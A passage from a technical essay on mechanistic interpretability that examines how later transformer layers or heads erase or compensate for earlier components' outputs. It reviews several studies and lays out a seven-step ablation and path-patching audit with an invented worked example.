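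*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares each layer's contribution with that of the layer before it, which at least identifies the layer that wrote what the next one may be erasing. A layer's contribution is everything its attention and MLP add to the residual stream at one token. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, the cosine similarity between adjacent contributions was around −0.2, and for some pairs of layers it was as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two thirds of each model.

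A similarity of −0.2 is much weaker opposition than Janiak and colleagues found. If the two contributions are equally long, the projection ratio is also −0.2, so the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Only 4% of the later contribution's squared length lies along the earlier one's direction. The individual similarities behind the averages had two peaks, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count any similarity below −0.1, roughly the dip between the peaks, as a correction.

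Two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Chance similarities between layers' contributions vary more than this, because the contributions don't use all the dimensions equally. In the layers with the most correction, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variance. So Patrawala and colleagues also compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. The average similarity was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

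This comparison also deals with the problem Janiak and colleagues left open. If each layer only cancelled a constant that the previous layer adds everywhere, mismatched tokens would give a similarity well below zero. They didn't, so most of the opposition must depend on the token or its position.

The researchers also considered whether normalisation could cause the correction. A layer reads a normalised stream, so it lacks information about the stream's actual size. It might write too much, and the next layer would then remove some of it. But the correction persists in Gemma 2, which also normalises the output of each attention or MLP layer, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. The correction is also selective, whereas a correction for size alone should reduce the whole contribution.

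Most of the opposition comes from MLP layers, which oppose the previous MLP layer and the attention layer just before them. Attention layers tend to reinforce other attention layers but also oppose earlier MLP layers. In GELU-4L, by contrast, attention heads were the main erasers.

### How the next layer responds

Opposition between neighbouring layers could still have a common cause, since both read nearly the same residual stream. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with that contribution. No other layer sits between the two, so a third component can't have passed the change on.

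When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier contribution completely, the similarity changed sign in some layers, most strongly in early ones. The next layer added some of what the earlier layer would have written, rather than opposing it. They say that this may be self-repair unrelated to the correction, and that such extreme interventions put the model in states it doesn't normally reach.

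A single linear relationship could produce both effects, though. Suppose the earlier layer writes x, with x = 1 in the clean run, and the next layer contributes 0.3 − 0.5x along the same direction. The next layer then writes −0.2 in the clean run, −0.7 if x is doubled and +0.3 if x is removed. It moves the stream towards 0.6 of the earlier layer's clean-run output, so it is neither purely an eraser nor purely a corrector. Ablating the earlier layer would raise the next layer's contribution by 0.5, of which 0.2 is the end of its opposition and 0.3 is new support.

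If that is what happens, erasure and self-repair are two ends of the same response, and there is no general answer to which one a layer performs. The near-linear curves fit this account better than they fit a separate backup that switches on near zero. Cosine similarity isn't ideal for checking this account because it also depends on everything else the later layer writes. Projecting the later layer's output onto the earlier contribution would show directly how much of that contribution the later layer added or removed at each dose.

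The straight line doesn't continue indefinitely. With much larger amplification, the correction began to weaken, possibly because the mechanism had reached its limit.

### Which directions the next layer removes

To see whether the next layer reduces everything equally, Patrawala and colleagues used its Jacobian, J, a matrix that describes how a small change Δ in the layer's input changes its output:

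output(x + Δ) ≈ output(x) + JΔ

They split J into directions by taking the eigenvectors of (J + Jᵀ)/2. Each eigenvalue λ gives the layer's response along its direction. The layer cancels an added unit completely if λ is −1, leaves it unchanged if λ is 0, and adds another half if λ is 0.5.

For each pair of layers, the analysis covered the 50 directions that held the most of the earlier contribution. In 50 pairs without correction, the eigenvalues had one peak at 0. In 50 pairs with correction, they clustered near −1 and 0.5. The next layer in these pairs therefore seems to remove some directions almost entirely and strengthen others, which rules out uniform shrinkage.

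This evidence is limited because the 50 directions cover only a little over 15% of the earlier contribution. The eigenvalues also measure how the layer responds to a change rather than how much it writes, so they can't distinguish an eraser from a corrector. The negative average similarity makes erasure more likely, but it describes the whole contribution rather than these directions. A direct check would be to project both layers' clean outputs onto the directions with eigenvalues near −1 and test whether the later output is the negative of the earlier one.

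### Proposals and rejections

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, using more context, removes the ones that don't fit. In the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer processing "202" might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis and say they "do not explicitly test" it.

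Their supporting evidence comes from comparing tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline token averaged 12.4 corrections on its way through the model, and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, often had high counts. In long documents, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding context. The model's start-of-text token, which has no earlier context, had almost no corrections.

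The ranking of individual tokens is less convincing than it looks. "Jul" had exactly 14 corrections at each of its 100 occurrences, and "Today" had 13 at each of its 100. The researchers generated 100 documents, so these tokens probably came from a fixed date line at the start of each conversation. If so, their counts reflect one repeated context rather than a general property of dates.

A simpler explanation is that many layers clear the same directions regardless of context. Each layer would then mostly oppose the one just before it, because anything earlier layers wrote in those directions would already be gone. This would also explain how a layer can oppose the previous layer specifically when it reads only the sum of everything written so far. To test between the two explanations, one could change the context so that a rejected candidate becomes correct. The next layer should then keep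 the candidate under propose-and-reject, but remove it if layers always clear the same directions.

Neither explanation fits memory management very well. A model that erased information to reuse space could keep it in the stream until every layer that needed it had read it. Patrawala and colleagues point out that immediate reversal allows only one later layer to use what was written. L0H2's output lasts longer, from layer 0 to layer 2, or about half the depth of a four-layer model.

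### The absence from GPT-2

Adjacent-layer correction is missing from two of the seven families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Backup heads were first found in GPT-2 Small, so backup behaviour doesn't require it. But Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, including Llama, and part of what they measured there could come from the next layer no longer correcting an output that has been removed.

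The absence also doesn't rule out erasure in GPT-2. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logits of predicted tokens, but its output is a small part of what its layer writes, so an average similarity between whole layers could easily miss it. The seven-family comparison therefore separates backup heads from only one form of erasure.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the missing pattern, because both GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply it to the outputs of their attention and MLP layers. If training randomly deletes parts of a layer's output, the next layer can't reliably cancel that output with precision. Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout creates backup heads, so dropout might both encourage backups and discourage corrections. This is speculation based on two families that differ from the others in many ways.

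### How the two cases meet the criteria

The table scores the two studies on the four criteria for deliberate erasure.

| Criterion | L0H2 in GELU-4L | Adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the writer in the clean run | Yes, strongly | Yes, weakly on average |
| Depends on the writer's output | Yes, but perhaps only on a constant part | Yes, almost in proportion |
| Selective | Suggestive evidence | Yes for directions, unclear for writers |
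| Learned in training | Probable, but without a direct test | Yes |

The evidence for L0H2 on the first two criteria is about as strong as one could expect from a single model. Selectivity is harder to judge. Janiak and colleagues measured every component's output and found the most striking removal for L0H2, so the six heads don't appear to cancel everything equally. They didn't check how much the heads reduce comparable directions that L0H2 doesn't use, or examine an untrained model. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because six heads consistently opposed the same output.

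For adjacent layers, the strongest evidence comes from how the opposition between them develops during training. Patrawala and colleagues examined training checkpoints from three OLMo models. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and it grew stronger and spread to more layers until training ended.

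The evidence is weakest on whether a layer specifically targets what the previous layer wrote. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative, so the next layer would reduce added content in most directions, whichever component had written it. An experimenter could test this by giving the layer a vector of the same size and in the same directions, but taken from another token or a layer further back. If the layer reduced that vector just as much, the removal would depend on the content and not on which component wrote it.

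## Experiments that separate erasure from compensation

Each study so far has run only some of the tests that can separate erasure from compensation. Janiak and colleagues cut the path from L0H2 to the heads that erase its output, but didn't vary the dose. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose, but never raised it above its natural amount. Running seven tests on the same component would settle much more, because each can rule out an explanation that the others can't.

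An invented example illustrates what each test can show. In the clean run, a writer contributes 2 to the correct token's logit. The three components under test, A, B and C, are each in a separate model, where the output is the writer's contribution plus whatever the tested component adds.

| Writer's coefficient | A writes | B writes | C writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean run) | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
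| 1 (half) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 (one and a half times) | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

Deleting the writer raises the suspect's contribution by 1.2 in all three models, so an ordinary ablation shows the same self-repair in each. A and B also have the same slope, −0.6, for the suspect's contribution against the writer's output. They differ in the clean run, where A's suspect erases part of the writer's output and B's suspect writes nothing. B's suspect replaces part of the missing output when the writer's output is lower than in the clean run. C's suspect responds only when the writer's output is removed completely.

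### Step 1: measure opposition in the clean run

The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text without any intervention, records the output of each component suspected of erasure, and projects it onto the output of the earlier component it may be erasing. Component A removes 60% of the earlier component's output, while B and C remove none. Because nothing has been ablated, these measurements can't reflect compensation. B and C aren't erasing on this prompt, whatever they do after an ablation.

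A score of zero is less informative for a whole layer, because opposing neurons can cancel out in the total. Averaging over prompts can also hide opposition. Suppose B pulls towards a coefficient of 2 on every prompt, and the writer naturally produces coefficients from 1 to 3. B would then add as much as 0.6 on some clean prompts and remove as much as 0.6 on others, so its average contribution would be near zero. Plotting B's contribution against the writer's for each prompt would reveal this.

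A negative score could also reflect a constant offset or a common cause. Repeating the measurement on mean-centred outputs, as suggested for L0H2, checks for the offset, but ruling out a common cause requires an intervention.

### Step 2: hide the writer from the suspect

The experimenter now removes the writer's output from the suspect's input and leaves it in place for everything else. The general technique is path patching. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, formalise it by giving every path through the network its own copy of the input. With a writer f₀ and a suspect f₁, the output is

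y = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

In a normal run, x₀ to x₃ are all the same text. To keep the writer's original output from reaching the suspect, the experimenter replaces only x₃. An ordinary ablation changes the writer's output on both of its paths, x₁ and x₃, so the measured effect combines the loss of that output with the suspect's response to the loss.

Cutting the path changes A's contribution from −1.2 to 0 and raises the output from 0.8 to 2. The contributions of B and C go from 0 to 1.2, and the output in their models overshoots to 3.2 because the writer's contribution is still there. A common-cause opponent wouldn't change, so this step rules it out. But A, B and C all change by 1.2, so the experimenter needs the levels from step 1 to tell A from the other two.

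If the suspect doesn't respond, the experimenter may have cut the wrong path. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small reads the name movers through its query, so cutting only its value input would probably leave its suppression unchanged. The writer's signal could also reach the suspect through an intermediate component whose output this patch doesn't change.

Path patching can miss erasure when several paths are patched together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count a set of paths as unimportant if replacing the input to all of them at once hardly changes the output. If a suspect erased the writer's output completely, the effects of the writer's direct path and its path through the suspect would cancel. The two paths together would then count as unimportant, although each has a large effect when patched alone.

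The method also tests only whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. With five voters, any three reproduce the result, so an account that lists only three passes the test. An account of a circuit could likewise pass while leaving out a backup.

### Step 3: vary the dose

Testing only doses 2 and 0 would give the same slope for every suspected component. At half the natural amount, however, C still writes nothing, while the outputs of A and B have moved halfway. C therefore acts as a switch, at least between the doses tested.

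Raising the writer to 3 distinguishes B from a backup that switches on gradually, because B writes −0.6 at that dose and the backup would write nothing. Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above the natural amount, so their data couldn't distinguish these two possibilities for a unit that contributes nothing in the clean run.

In a related test with a larger intervention, Rushing and Nanda tripled a head's output and added it to the stream that the same head reads. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the correct token, in proportion to how much of its output they added. This suggests that the head does less when the stream already contains what it would add, as B would. But a head never reads its own output in a normal run, so the test provides little evidence about how the head responds to another component's output.

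The experimenter should also try smaller increases, in case the suspect has reached its limit at 3. The tested doses can also miss a threshold. If C switched on at 0.4, its row in the table would look the same, and the experimenter would need extra doses near zero to find the threshold. The writer's range on ordinary text helps the experimenter judge which doses are normal. If its coefficient usually lies between 1 and 4, then 3 is an ordinary value and 0 is unusual.

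### Step 4: use the output from a matched input

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's predictions. The replacement deletes information about the text, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the text as a different text. It can also contradict what other components have written, producing activations that did not occur in training.

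To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal prediction on text X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two. Li and Janson tested the optimal constant on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, it did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as outputs from random other prompts, and 33.0% as much as the average output. All four replacements remove all the information the component's output carries about the current text, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

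Optimal ablation may not be the best choice for finding erasure. Every downstream component can respond during the search for a*, so the search may select a value at which compensation works especially well. If the writer's output is nearly constant, as L0H2's may be, the optimal constant could also restore most of that output, and the erasers would continue to remove it. Mean ablation shares this second drawback.

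Counterfactual ablation replaces the writer's output with its output on a matched input, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. Suppose the matched input gives the writer a coefficient of −2. A then writes 1.2 and B writes 2.4, as expected from their straight lines, while C writes nothing because it responds to a missing signal rather than a wrong one. Mean ablation would be misleading here if the writer produces only 2 or −2 on real text and averages 0, because no real text produces 0 and it is the only value that triggers C.

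The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Replacing the output of head 5.6 with its output for a different N left the rate at 88.0%, but adding noise to the head's input lowered it to 82.5%. Both prompts in each pair contained a number, so the patch couldn't show whether later components used or erased the information that N was a number.

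| Method | Replacement | What it assumes | How it can mislead a test for erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Zero means "no signal" to later components | It may reverse or amplify the signal, and it often shrinks the stream |
| Mean ablation | Average over many texts | The average is neutral | No text may produce the average, and any constant part stays in place |
| Resample ablation | Output on a random other text | The other text's signal is irrelevant | The suspect may respond to the new signal |
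| Counterfactual ablation | Output on a matched text | The pair differs only in the information under test | It can't detect erasure of anything the two texts share |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that best preserves predictions | The least possible damage reflects the value of the lost information | It may favour a constant that later components compensate for well |

### Step 5: hold everything else fixed, then release it

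The experimenter ablates the writer and holds every downstream output and normalisation scale at its clean value. The output then falls by the writer's direct effect, which is 2 in the audit. Next the experimenter releases the final normalisation scale, the suspect and the other components one at a time, and records how much of the drop each release reverses.

Rushing and Nanda isolated rescaling in this way. In the audit, unfreezing only the suspected component restores 1.2 in all three models. Because everything else stays frozen, neither rescaling nor another component can explain the recovery.

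In a real model, the result may depend on the order in which the experimenter unfreezes components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 Small by replacing their outputs with their outputs on sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablating the heads outside the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's 26 heads were already ablated. Whether those outside heads help or harm the prediction therefore depends on what else the experimenter has changed. Trying several orders would show how much the order matters, but even ten components have 1,024 combinations of frozen and free.

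Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure such dependence with an interaction term. Let Y be the logit difference, a the clean prompt and a′ the comparison prompt, and let M and M′ be the writer's outputs on them. Then

cost of removing the writer = Y(a) − Y(a, M′)

gain from adding the writer = Y(a′, M) − Y(a′)

interaction = cost − gain

Adding name mover 9.9 to the comparison run raised performance by 2.575, enough to recover most of it, but removing the head from the clean run lowered performance by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281.

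The interaction is zero if the writer's effect adds to everything else. In the audit, A and B each have a cost and a gain of 0.8, so the interaction is zero for both and can't distinguish them. If C acts only on prompts that call for the writer's answer, it has a gain of 2 and a cost of 0.8. The resulting interaction of −1.2 looks like the effect of a backup.

But some erasers would produce the same figure. A copy-suppressing head could remove 1.2 of the writer's contribution in the clean run and nothing in the comparison run, where the word is missing. The loss would again be 0.8 and the gain 2, so the interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9 could reflect backups, copy suppression or both.

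Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the writer's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the writer, and the maximum curvature of the downstream computation. More similar prompts should therefore give smaller interactions. When the comparison prompt only swapped the two names, ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by cost and by gain gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.919. The correlation was 0.509 when the comparison prompt used unrelated names. But swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so the comparison hides heads that detect the repetition.

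### Step 6: freeze the suspect while ablating the writer

To test whether the suspect accounts for the repair, the experimenter ablates the writer, holds what the suspect writes at its clean-run value, and leaves everything else free to change. In the audit, the output now falls by the full 2 in every model, from 0.8 to −1.2 with A and from 2 to 0 with B or C. The suspect's change therefore caused all of the repair, but the size of the fall doesn't show whether that change was released erasure or new support.

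Gong and colleagues ran this test on the heads their method identified as backups in GPT-2 Small. After they removed the name movers, holding those heads at their clean outputs sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so the heads do contribute to self-repair as a group.

Results for individual backup heads are less clear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much removing each one hurt performance with the name movers present and absent. For head 10.2, the harm rose from 0.05 to 0.31. For heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, it changed by at most 0.02. These small changes weaken the case that 10.1 and 10.10, two of the clearest candidates, take over for the name movers. They don't refute it, because other components may compensate when an experimenter removes a single backup.

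The same problem affects freezing, as Gupta and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-1B showed, so a small additional fall doesn't clear a suspect.

### States that no text produces

On ordinary text, A always writes −0.6 times the writer's coefficient, so their coefficients (writer first) can be (2, −1.2), (1, −0.6) or (0, 0). Removing the writer while freezing A at −1.2 produces (0, −1.2). A's output then has nothing to cancel, and later components receive a combination that A's normal behaviour rules out. Removing the writer's output from only the suspect's input also creates a mismatch, because the suspect and the rest of the model then receive different versions of the residual stream.

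Rushing and Nanda's concern about unnatural states already applies to ablation alone. Freezing fixes another value and can take the model even further from normal operation. Smaller changes should reduce this problem. If the experimenter lowers the writer only from 2 to 1.5 and freezes A, the pair is (1.5, −1.2), which puts A much closer to its normal value of −0.9. If the small and large interventions give proportional results, the unnatural state probably isn't responsible for them.

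Even perfect measurements would not settle which components are responsible for an effect. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it is the component that has the effect in the intact network or those that compensate after its removal. They suggest using actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, and cite Joseph Halpern's 2016 work. Under one of Halpern's definitions, something can count as a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while certain other variables kept their actual values.

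This fits the backup case well. The writer supplies the whole output in C's model, but ablating it alone lowers the output by only 0.8. If C keeps its actual value of 0, removing the writer lowers the output by 2, and the writer gets full credit. Step 6 is an experiment of this kind.

The same reasoning gives a more awkward result for erasure. Suppose an eraser cancelled the writer completely, so that the output was 0 whether or not the writer was present. Freezing the eraser at −2 and removing the writer would change the output to −2. The writer would therefore count as a cause of the output being 0, even though it made no net difference. Whether to accept that conclusion depends partly on whether a network where the eraser stays active with nothing to erase is a fair comparison. Halpern's theory can give less weight to abnormal situations, but researchers would have to decide what counts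 as abnormal inside a network.

### Step 7: repeat with random directions and other writers

Component A, the suspected eraser, would pass many of the earlier tests even if it reduced everything it reads, so the experimenter repeats the intervention with other vectors of the same size. Suppose removing the original writer's output changed A's contribution along that output by 1.2. If removing an unrelated writer's output changes A's contribution along that second output by only 0.1, A is fairly selective. If the change is 1.1, A is shrinking its input in general.

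Random directions are an easy control to pass because a suspected component may barely respond to them. Outputs of other writers, or of the same writer on other texts, are a harder test. For a demanding version of this control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far removing them shifted the model's output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the chance of ranking a known backup above another head fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

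Matching the size of an intervention doesn't prevent every artefact, especially if the experimenter has searched for a direction that changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a direction can work through a pathway that the model wasn't using. They combine two perpendicular directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

Two prompts differ along the disconnected direction, which has no effect on later computation. The dormant direction can change the output, but its value is the same on both prompts. Suppose the prompts differ by 4 along the disconnected direction. Copying the value along v from one prompt to the other then adds 2 along each direction. The change along the dormant direction alters the output, even though the prompts never differed there.

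Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching this direction lowered the logit difference on the indirect object task by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. The same paper points out that an edit along one learned direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations, so checking the edit's size wouldn't catch the problem.

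According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. An effect might well reveal something about what the network can do. But erasure concerns what the network does in the clean run, and a response through a dormant pathway can't show that.

Makelov and colleagues note that the same facts have an equivalent description, in which a component contains two directions whose effects normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. Whether this looks like erasure depends on which pair of directions the experimenter uses to describe a single vector. Erasure between components doesn't have this ambiguity, because the writer and the eraser add separate vectors at different points in the network. A sensible safeguard is to replace the writer's whole output as well as its value along the chosen direction. Makelov and colleagues also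 consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than directions inside an MLP layer.

### What each result permits

If there is time for only two steps, the first two are the best choice because they establish that the suspect opposes the writer and does so because it reads the writer's output. Step 3 is the most useful addition if the suspect writes nothing in the clean run. None of the seven steps tests whether the model learned the opposition in training. That requires comparing the model with earlier checkpoints or an untrained model. The table gives the results for the invented audit.

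| Step and measurement | A | B | C | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution in the clean run | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | Only A opposes the writer, but a common cause is still possible |
| 2. Contribution with the writer hidden | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | All three read the writer, so A's opposition isn't due to a common cause |
| 3. Contributions at half and one and a half times the dose | −0.6, −1.8 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0, 0 | A and B respond in proportion, while C acts as a switch |
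| 4. Contribution with a matched output of −2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | C responds to a missing signal but not to a reversed one |
| 5. Loss restored by releasing only the suspect | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | The suspect can produce the repair without rescaling or help from other components |
| 6. Fall in output with the suspect frozen | 2 | 2 | 2 | The suspect accounts for all of the repair, which could be of either kind |
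| 7. Change after removing an unrelated writer of equal size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | The response is selective; a change near 1.2 would mean that it is general |
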